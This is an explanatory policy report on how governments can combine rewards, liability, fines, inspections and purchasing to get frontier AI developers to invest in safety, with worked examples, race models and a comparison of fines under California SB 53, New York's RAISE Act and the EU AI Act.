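# Carrots and sticks in technology regulation: combining rewards, liability, purchasing and enforcement so that AI companies protect the public

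## Why companies spend too little on safety, and what governments can change

Governments use technology regulation to get the companies that build new technology to protect the public. Penalties, or sticks, are the fines, awards of damages and orders to stop selling that a company faces when it fails a safety condition or causes harm. Rewards, or carrots, are benefits that a company gets only if it meets a safety condition, such as money, a government contract or protection from some lawsuits. Most governments use both, and the practical problem is finding a mixture that changes what companies do.

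The mix of rewards and penalties for artificial intelligence (AI) companies is still taking shape. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. The bills cover subjects ranging from faked videos and biased decisions by software to AI systems that go rogue. The largest potential harms come from frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

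### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost of a company's activity that other people bear. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The factory pays for its coal but not for the extra laundry, so it burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for both.

Economists define the efficient level of care as the point at which another dollar spent on precaution prevents exactly one dollar of harm, no matter who suffers it. A company that counts only its own losses spends too little on safety to reach that point. The legal scholar Weil considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI, because developers create risks that other people bear, including the risk that a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the more everyday example of AI systems that make intimate images of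 people without their consent, which harms the victims psychologically and socially.

Lawsuits can move some of these costs back to the company. But the same report notes that people often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish all they know about their own risks. It also notes that responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Companies have even less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse or slow to appear.

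### Harms larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for a harm, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. A firm worth $2 billion goes bankrupt whether the judgment is for $3 billion or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to take more care to prevent the larger disaster.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on the size of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) considers harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. It concludes that no AI firm could cover such harm alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a much smaller loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft,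 Meta and Amazon could absorb that loss, while many of the startups would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the outcome depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These findings use company finances from mid-2025, which are badly out of date, so the results for particular companies no longer mean much. Checking whether a company could absorb a $20 billion loss is still a good test.

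Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks inability to pay is not the main reason companies spend too little on safety. Trout's intuition, which is not a finding, is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not run their companies much differently if the law made them keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident. This suggests that companies face some other pressure that holding more cash would not relieve.

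### The race

A company that tests a model for another two months must pay for salaries and computing time, but it may lose more money from customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime. Friedman describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A company that presses on takes customers from rivals that slow down and avoids losing its own to rivals that don't. Friedman quotes Musk, who had held back on AI and humanoid robots for years, as saying "I'd rather be a participant" after he decided that both were coming anyway.

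AI startups run at a loss on investors' money, and one that falls behind in the race may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Trout argues that, compared with this threat, a rare disaster at some unknown date matters little to the people in charge. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the reports cover a handful of cases from 2024 and 2025, and researchers in most fields would probably like to see more of their own kind of research.

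*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the externality. In its model, three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. A lab that speeds up counts only its own share of the added danger but keeps the whole gain in its chances of winning a prize for arriving first. When the labs race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research, set to serve the labs' joint interest, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 percent. Rivalry for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent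 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a forecasting group's scenario, then adjusted the strength of the rivalry until the model produced the assumed speed, so none of these numbers is a real-world estimate. The comparisons between policies are more interesting. In the model, if one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. If a rule makes every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power but doesn't limit speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. Gan sees the same gap in the White House accord, because audits may lower risk but each signatory still gains as much as before from going faster.

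Rivalry does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, both firms race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can persist. When the risk is high enough, only restraint can, because each firm has too much of its own to lose. Public statements show some sign of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support.

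But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because the disaster would end their own profits. They would not have that reason if the harm ruined strangers and left the developers in business. Restraint also becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that stops holding back can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms would stop when risk is high if and only if their rivals stopped, so their decision depends largely on whether they can see that the others have stopped.

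Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when that risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach 60 percent, but they found no difference. Later analysis showed that players chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. This is weak evidence because the pattern was found after the prediction had failed, and people playing a game are not in the same position as a company's board. Still, it fits the view that companies pay more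 attention to each other than to the risk of a setback.

### Research that rivals can copy

Safety research is prone to spillovers, which are benefits of one company's research that go to others who did not pay for it. Friedman's example is alignment tools, software that helps keep an AI system to the aims its developers intended. Any number of companies can use the same tool at once, and after its release they can copy it or work out how it was made. The company that paid for the research therefore collects only a small part of its value.

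Trout expects companies to underspend most on exploratory work, such as new ways of building AI systems with provable guarantees of safety. Such work requires heavy spending at the start and may produce nothing. Companies readily refine established methods because doing so improves their products. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that companies are tempted to keep a safety technique secret when it gives them a competitive advantage, so the public loses in that case too.

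Lack of money does not explain why AI companies neglect safety. OpenAI had plenty of capital and publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got 1 to 2 percent.

### What pushes companies towards safety

Companies would spend something on safety even if governments left them alone, because customers want products that work. A chatbot that invents facts is useless to a bank, and a firm that fixed this problem would win a lot of business, so firms work on it without any law requiring them to. Business customers who bear costs from unsafe models will also pay more for safer ones, a mechanism that *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out formally.

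Arbel gives two examples from the car industry. Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard, let competitors use the design, and went on to build one of the industry's best-known brands on safety. Safety can therefore sell, but a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Many of the harms people fear from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. They would also be so rare that customers could not tell whether a company had avoided them through care or luck.

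A good reputation is valuable to a company, but it depends partly on how the rest of the industry behaves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and plant owners learned that each of them depended on the conduct of the worst. They set up a body to police themselves, but only after the accident. Until an accident happens, a company that cuts corners keeps the savings, while most of the damage it risks to the industry's reputation would fall on its competitors.

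Staff have more leverage than in most industries, because talent is scarce and California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a rival. Arbel thinks a reputation for good safety work could help a company recruit. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. This is the best-known use of staff leverage, but its aim was not to improve safety. Investors are the least certain of these allies, because although a disaster could wipe out their stake, they mostly press startups for growth.

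All of these forces work best on frequent faults that annoy paying customers. They are weakest against rare disasters that harm outsiders, so the case for government action is stronger there.

### The example developer

A hypothetical example shows what government action has to achieve. An AI developer can spend $40 million a year on a safety measure, such as stricter testing and monitoring. The measure cuts the chance that the developer's model causes $10 billion of harm in a given year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It therefore saves society 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, a year on average, which is more than it costs.

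The company has only $2 billion to lose. If the harm happens, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $8 billion. The safety measure would therefore save the company an expected 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year, so it declines to adopt the measure.

| | Society as a whole | The example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly saving from the measure | $50 million | $10 million |
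| Yearly cost of the measure | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net result | gain of $10 million | loss of $30 million |

The gap to close is $30 million a year. A company with more than $8 billion to lose would have no gap and would buy the measure without being prompted. The table leaves out the race between companies and the spillovers. The gap would be wider if the measure also delayed a product and lost the company customers.

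The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent, while a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. This uncertainty matters for policy because a small change in the estimates can reverse the conclusion. If the measure in the example cut the yearly chance of harm by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would save society $30 million, less than it costs, and the company would be right to refuse it.

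### The instruments

Governments can make carelessness more expensive or safety cheaper. With fines and inspections, the expected cost of breaking a safety rule is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that the authority imposes it. Liability lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation, and an article in Lawfare explains that the prospect of a costly judgment or settlement can make a company more careful beforehand. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Insurance replaces the risk of a ruinous bill with a regular premium, which an insurer can lower for a company that takes precautions.

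Legal relief gives companies legal protection in exchange for safety work. It can take the form of a safe harbor, which shields a company from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, or preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Self-reporting leniency reduces the penalty for a company that discloses its own violation or incident. Subsidies, including tax credits, cover part of the cost of safety work. Public recognition, such as an award or a ranking, adds prestige that may help a company attract customers and recruits. Government purchasing makes safety a condition of public contracts. Third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a company's safety practices, provide the evidence officials need to apply most of the other instruments.

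## Choosing between a reward and a penalty

The example developer turns down a $40 million safety measure because the measure would save it only $10 million. A government can close this gap by paying the developer $30 million if it adopts the measure, or by imposing an expected penalty of $30 million if it does not. Either policy leaves the developer indifferent at $30 million and $1 million better off adopting the measure at $31 million.

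| | Company adopts the measure | Company refuses | Advantage of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | loses $30 million | loses nothing | −$30 million |
| Reward of $31 million | gains $1 million | loses nothing | $1 million |
| Expected penalty of $31 million | loses $30 million | loses $31 million | $1 million |

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) shows that a reward and a penalty of the same size give companies the same incentive to comply, even when enforcement is imperfect. If officials examine only one company in ten, either must be ten times as large as it would be if they examined every company. Mistakes also weaken both equally. If inspectors wrongly fail 10 percent of the companies that comply and wrongly pass 10 percent of those that don't, the incentive falls by a fifth. Offsetting the $30 million a company gains by not complying then takes a reward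 or a fine of $37.5 million. The choice between them therefore depends on their other effects.

### Who pays

The reward leaves the company $1 million better off at the end of the year and costs taxpayers $31 million. With the penalty, the company loses $30 million and taxpayers pay only for inspections. The legal scholar Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, generally prefers penalties, partly because fines bring in money that a government would otherwise have to raise in a costlier way, while rewards add to what it must raise.

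The difference can determine whether a policy is worth having. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. The safety measure gains society $10 million a year, so if that extra cost is more than about 32 cents per dollar, raising the $31 million wastes more than the measure gains.

Rewards also produce windfall payments, where the government pays a company for something it would have done anyway. Suppose the example developer has nine richer rivals that would buy the measure without prompting, and the government cannot tell which of the ten needs the reward. A $31 million reward open to all ten costs $310 million a year and changes one company's decision. A penalty costs the other nine nothing extra, because they already comply.

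Governments rarely know how much compliance costs each company, so they usually can't pay each one just enough to comply. Their inspectors also make mistakes. If inspectors sometimes approve a company that did nothing, every company has some chance of being rewarded without complying, and the government must offer a larger reward to make compliance worthwhile.

Random checks also affect who bears the risk. If officials examine one company in ten, a company that passes must receive $310 million, and nine in ten of the companies that bought the measure get no reward. With a $310 million fine and accurate inspectors, only companies that break the rule run a risk. Cautious companies therefore respond more strongly to the fine than to the reward, and the reverse is true of companies that like to gamble. Startups that bet investors' money on winning a race may be closer to the gamblers.

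A government's budget limits the rewards it can offer, and a company's wealth limits the fine it can pay. The example developer has $2 billion, so if officials catch fewer than 1.5 percent of violations, even a fine of the full amount will not close the gap.

### Extra companies

Paying companies to improve safety makes their industry more profitable, which can draw in more companies. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci describe this as a familiar problem with paying polluters to clean up, because the number of factories may grow even as each one becomes cleaner. Economists who study pollution therefore tend to recommend penalizing activities that harm others and rewarding those that benefit others.

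In the example, even with the safety measure in place, the developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, or $50 million a year on average. If the reward attracts one more developer of the same kind, that company adds as much expected harm as the measure removes at the first one. This cancels the safety gain, though the new company's products might be worth the risk.

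This danger is probably small at the frontier, because training the most capable models costs so much that no one would start doing it for $31 million a year. The danger is greater when smaller developers can also get a subsidy, because the money could keep a careless firm in business.

Penalties, by contrast, lead some firms to leave the industry or never enter it, because even a company that complies has to pay for the required measure. This is desirable if those firms' activity does more harm than good, but wasteful if their products are worth the risk that remains after compliance.

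### Threats that a government can use again

If there were five companies like the example developer and all of them complied, rewarding them would cost the government $155 million every year. Threatening them with penalties could cost far less. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) explain in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* that a government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so it can use the same threat again, but it must pay a reward each time a company complies.

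In an extreme case, a dictator with a single bullet rules six billion people. The population could easily survive the loss of one person, but no one wants to be that person, so everyone obeys.

A regulator with few staff can use the same logic. Suppose it can pursue only one case a year, which ends in a $31 million fine. It announces the order in which it will inspect the five developers. The first complies, because refusing would save it $30 million but bring a $31 million fine. The regulator still has its one case available, so the second developer faces the same threat and also complies, and so on to the fifth. In the formal model, the effect of the threat grows with the number of parties.

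The effect disappears if the companies can act together. If five developers all refused, they would together save $150 million and incur one $31 million fine, which they could split. Frontier developers are few and already deal with one another, as the White House accord shows. They seem unlikely to agree openly to break the law, but they can lawfully lobby against a rule together or challenge it in court.

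A regulator can also weaken its threat by dividing one fine among all the violators. If all five companies refuse to comply, each pays only $6.2 million, so none has a reason to be the first to spend $30 million on complying. The regulator can avoid this by charging the whole fine to the first violator in the announced order.

Threats that require few resources are also easier to abuse. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting, collects $90 from its owner, and returns the next day with the same demand. An official with broad powers to punish could likewise extract one concession after another. Rewards are less open to this abuse because a company can turn down a bad offer and be no worse off.

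These are theoretical results. In their 2017 review, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest acknowledge that researchers have not tested most of the effects they identify.

### When the regulator does not know what to ask for

Modern governments rely more and more on rewards, even though threats cost little when people comply. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci attribute this trend to the growing complexity of society. Penalties work best when everyone can comply at a similar cost and the lawmaker knows that cost. The lawmaker can then set the penalty high enough that everyone complies and nobody pays it.

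Rewards work better than penalties when lawmakers cannot say who should do what. A law that fined people for failing to compose good songs would punish almost everyone, since few people can do it and no official knows who they are. Copyright instead rewards those who succeed. The law of the sea requires a ship's crew to save a drowning person if they can do so without serious danger, because it is obvious what to do and who should do it. But it offers a reward for saving cargo from a sinking ship, because someone has to decide which goods to take, how much weight to add and which ship is best placed to help.

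Rewards are also fairer when the government needs a much larger effort from some people than from others. A state that wants land for a highway compensates the owners because otherwise a few families would bear the whole loss for everyone's benefit. The AI equivalent might be asking one developer to spend heavily on a safety tool and then give it to all its rivals.

Rewards give companies a reason to prove to the government what safety work they have done, whereas a company that fears a penalty has a reason to hide what it has failed to do. This favours rewards where officials cannot easily observe safety work from outside. But rewards also give companies a reason to exaggerate, so the government still has to check their claims.

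Companies also have to trust the government. Once a company has done the work, the government can save money by withholding the reward or raise money by inventing a violation and collecting a fine. The temptation is the same in both cases, but a promise to pay rewards over ten years also depends on legislatures that have not yet been elected.

### Galle's objections, and safety research as a test

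Galle attributes the spread of rewards to politics. The small, organised industry that would pay a penalty fights it hard, while few members of the public, who would benefit, care enough to fight for it. Politicians therefore create more rewards than good policy would justify, often as tax breaks. Galle thinks local governments face particular pressure to do this, and sees that as a reason to leave more decisions to national government.

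Some environmental scholars accept rewarding companies because they think no policy would pass otherwise. Galle compares this to giving in to blackmail, because companies learn they can earn more by first making the problem worse or withholding something the public needs.

This conflicts directly with the case for rewards in AI. Arbel recommends them partly because American politicians currently have little interest in mandates, and argues that rewards would not limit what a later government could do. If Galle is right, rewards could make later rules harder to pass. A developer that expects a subsidy next year has a reason to put off safety work this year, and an industry that has been paid to be careful will resist doing the same work without payment.

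Whether a reward or a penalty is better depends on what the government wants done. The developer in the example knows how to carry out its safety measure but refuses because of the cost. Paying it would reward the refusal, so Galle's objection is strong. The objection is also strong for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because methods for such tests exist, officials can check whether a company has run them, and a penalty for skipping them would be easy to understand.

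Exploratory safety research, by contrast, favours a reward for results. Arbel points out that nobody has yet found the AI equivalent of the three-point seat belt. The government cannot sensibly fine a company for failing to discover something that may not exist, and it does not know which company is most likely to succeed. The same difficulty arises with songs and sunken cargo. Blackmail is also less of a worry, because a company that holds back may lose the prize to a rival.

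Galle would still look for a penalty. Penalties can encourage people to benefit others as well as discourage them from doing harm, and Galle asks why governments reward charitable donors instead of penalizing people who give too little. For safety research, the equivalent would be a charge on every developer that devotes less than a set share of its computing power to safety. Such a charge could make a company keep a promise like OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, but it could not ensure that the research was good, because a company could meet the target with routine work.

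A reward has a similar problem if officials cannot recognise a good result. Arbel cites studies in which scores on many safety tests rose with the model's general ability, so a company can present ordinary progress as safety work. Arbel doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into stronger models, since they already invest so heavily in those. But a company could simply relabel work it had already planned and collect a windfall while doing little more than extra paperwork.

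The better choice between a reward and a penalty can change as knowledge improves. While only a few companies use a new safety method, a government has few rewards to pay. Once most companies use it, penalties are cheaper to administer because few companies incur one. By then the regulator also knows what to require. A government can therefore start by rewarding companies for discovering a method and later penalize those that fail to use it. Companies are less likely to hold out for further payments if the law sets the date of the change in advance.

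### A model of the AI supply chain

The comparison so far has treated each company separately, but one developer often supplies a model to many other businesses, and each of them can spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, analyses a market with one model provider and several competing downstream firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty.

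The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much to spend on further safety training, and competes for customers. Accidents become rarer as the provider and the firms train the model on more safety data, but each addition helps less than the last. The provider's data is less useful to a firm than data about the firm's own business. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training does not make the model less useful.

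The provider may spend too little on safety because it bears the full cost and collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save ten firms $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the provider can recover 40 percent of that through higher fees, it gets back only $800,000 and does not do the training. The ten firms would gain by paying the provider more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided. Downstream firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what each one gains comes at its rivals' expense.

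When the provider spends more on safety, the firms cut back their own safety work. As long as they are still doing some, the cut exactly offsets the provider's extra effort, and the finished product is no safer. The effects of policy are therefore less straightforward than they seem.

| Policy | Safety of the finished product | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for downstream firms | rises if the minimum is above what they would choose anyway | may rise under a moderate rule, falls under a strict one |
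| Audits that enforce a minimum for the provider | rises only if the provider must go beyond what the firms would reach by themselves | may rise under a moderate rule, falls under a strict one |
| Higher fines for accidents | rises | falls |
| Subsidy to downstream firms | rises if they still do safety work of their own | rises, at public expense |
| Subsidy to the provider | rises if the firms have stopped doing their own | rises, at public expense |

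A moderate audit requirement can save the industry money without making anyone safer, because the provider does work once that each firm would otherwise repeat. A very strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy directly addresses the provider's reason for spending too little, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies involved could cover part of the cost.

The results of such models depend on their assumptions. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, a weak safety rule could make products less safe. That does not happen in Tsoy's model, which represents costs, competition and bargaining differently. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and identical downstream firms.

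The model's largest limitation is that it excludes catastrophic risk. Its companies care about safety only because accidents cost the downstream firms money. In the example developer's case, most of the $10 billion of harm falls on people outside the supply chain, who have no part in the companies' negotiations over fees. The model is useful for analyzing chatbots that give bad advice but of little use for analyzing disasters.

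### When a fine becomes a price

The discussion so far assumes that a fine discourages the behaviour it punishes. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested that assumption in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine.

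A likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. Parents may also have learned that the worst consequence of being late was a small fine. Either way, they did not go back to being as punctual as before when the fine was removed.

The comparison with parents only partly applies to companies. A board that already weighs safety in terms of costs and benefits has less guilt to lose, and a large enough fine should still change its decision. But the people who do the safety work are more like the parents. An engineer who objects to skipping a test has a stronger case if skipping it is a breach of duty than if the company has budgeted for the fine. An expected fine of $5 million would leave the example developer $25 million better off refusing the measure, and the fine might also weaken the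 engineer's argument. A regulator that cannot impose a substantial fine may do better to publicize the violation or order the company to correct it.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies because it involved small sums and private individuals. It also does not count in favour of rewards, because paying people for something they regard as a duty could change their view of it in the same way.

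### A decision table

The choice also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A company can decline a reward and carry on as before. That may be acceptable when the damage can be repaired later, but it makes a reward a poor safeguard against an irreversible disaster. A fine after such a disaster is little better, because the company may be bankrupt by then. To prevent such disasters, the government needs the power to stop the activity and to penalize a company, before any harm occurs, for failing to take precautions.

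A penalty suits the example developer's safety measure better, because the measure is well understood, is easy to check and guards against irreversible harm. Exploratory safety research is better encouraged with a reward, since it has no agreed standard and is hard to judge from outside. Where the answers in the table conflict, the government can often divide the task, for example by requiring the tests that companies already know how to run and paying for the invention of better ones.

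| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a known safety standard? | Penalise companies that fail to meet it. | Reward results that show what the standard should be. |
| Can officials observe the company's effort? | Penalise a lack of effort. | Reward companies that can prove a result, and check the proof. |
| Are there many companies? | Prefer penalties, because every company that complies would collect a reward. | Rewards are affordable, and penalties must hold up if the companies resist together. |
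| Can someone reverse the harm? | Either can work, and there is time to correct a mistake. | Penalise missing precautions before harm occurs, and use rewards only as an addition. |

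## Setting fines, inspections and the power to stop a product

The example developer gains $30 million a year by refusing its safety measure, so a penalty works only if the company expects to lose more than that. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. On this view, a fine deters a company if

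probability of detection × fine > gain from non-compliance.

If a company gains $30 million by refusing to comply and officials catch one violation in five, the fine must exceed $150 million ($30 million ÷ 0.2) to make refusing unprofitable on average. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, and the company is still $29.8 million better off refusing.

| Chance that the company pays | Fine needed | Expected penalty under a $1 million cap |
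|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | more than $30 million | $1 million |
| 50 percent | more than $60 million | $0.5 million |
| 20 percent | more than $150 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 percent | more than $600 million | $0.05 million |
| 1 percent | more than $3 billion | $0.01 million |

The probability in the formula is the chance that a violation ends in payment. If officials notice half of all violations, can prove 80 percent of those and win half of the appeals, companies pay for one violation in five. If a company pays five years later and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the $150 million fine must rise to about $242 million to have the same effect. Competition can also raise the fine needed. If the measure delays a product and the developer loses $50 million in sales, the gain from refusing becomes $80 million and the fine must exceed $400 million, even if it is paid immediately.

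Combining enormous fines with very few inspectors has several problems besides the limit of a company's wealth. The approach seems to follow from Becker's formula, since a legislature can raise a fine for free but must pay inspectors' salaries. But judges hesitate to ruin a firm over a missing test, so a larger fine can lower the chance that anyone imposes it. And if skipping a test already carries the maximum fine, a company that has skipped one risks no further penalty by lying about it. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much better evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. Companies may weigh penalties more carefully than individual criminals do, but the finding is still a reason to distrust relying on a tiny chance of a huge fine.

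### The fines in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that this cap applies even when an incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can still sue for compensation, which the cap does not limit.

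New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum fine for a first violation and a maximum of $3 million for later ones, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models a share of their worldwide revenue. The last column below assumes that the example developer has revenue of $1 billion a year and that officials catch one violation in five.

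| Law | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 | Expected penalty for the example developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 | $0.2 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | takes effect January 1, 2027 | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of yearly revenue, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2, 2026 | $6 million |

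None of these comes near $30 million. The American fines are trivial for a large developer. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $150 million in less than a day.

The European fine is a serious threat to a company of that size. Three percent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion, and a one-in-five chance of paying it would cost $400 million on average. But the example developer would need revenue of more than $5 billion for 3 percent of it to exceed $150 million. A cap tied to revenue is therefore weakest against a small company with a dangerous model.

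A legislature could tie the maximum fine to what the company gained. American federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain or the victims' loss. The example developer gained $30 million, so its maximum fine would be $60 million, but with a 20 percent chance of detection the expected penalty is only $12 million. To deter the company, the multiple has to be at least one divided by the probability of detection, which is five in this case.

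Schwarcz and Wolff defend California's approach because they think the state needs information about AI risks more than it needs large penalties. The arithmetic partly supports them. An expected penalty of $200,000 is enough to make a company file a report that costs $100,000 in staff time, but far too small to make it buy a $40 million safety measure. SB 53 might not require that measure anyway. The law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that never promised the measure could refuse it without breaking the framework. A heavier fine on the same terms could even lead companies to promise less.

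### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator that cannot raise its fines can try to catch more violations, and it can learn about others by reducing fines for companies that report their own. Most regulators have too few inspectors to visit everyone, so it matters which companies they choose.

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington asked why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from the same small fines if it inspects past violators more often and lets them return to lighter treatment by complying.

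Suppose a regulator oversees eleven companies like the example developer. It can inspect two a year and fine a violator at most $10 million. If it picks the two at random, each company faces an expected penalty of $1.8 million, and all eleven refuse the measure. Now suppose the regulator puts any company it catches on a watch list, always inspects the listed company the next year, and uses its other visit on one of the remaining ten.

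The listed company can keep refusing to comply and pay a $10 million fine every year. Or it can spend $30 million to comply for one year, pass the inspection and leave the list. It then expects to stay off the list for about ten years before an inspector catches it again and it pays another $10 million fine. That cycle costs $40 million over eleven years, or about $3.6 million a year. The company therefore prefers to comply while it is on the list, even though a year of compliance costs three times as much as the fine.

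The weakness is that only one company in eleven complies at any time. For routine pollution, that may be an acceptable result from two inspections, but in frontier AI, ten companies would still be taking the risk that the measure was meant to reduce. Watch lists make most sense for regulators with thousands of sites to cover. There are so few frontier developers that a government could afford to inspect them all, and the hard part would be finding inspectors who understand the models.

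### What inspections have achieved elsewhere

California's workplace safety agency chose some of the sites it inspected in dangerous industries at random, which allowed an unusually clean test of whether inspections work. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

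Random selection makes this strong evidence about workplaces, but the evidence is harder to apply to AI. A safety inspector knows what an unguarded saw looks like, and the owner can fix it cheaply. Inspectors of AI developers would have a similar advantage only with known problems, such as a required test the company did not run or a model file it left unprotected.

More frequent inspections don't always improve compliance much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 factories. They roughly doubled the rate of inspection for half of the factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more than the rest.

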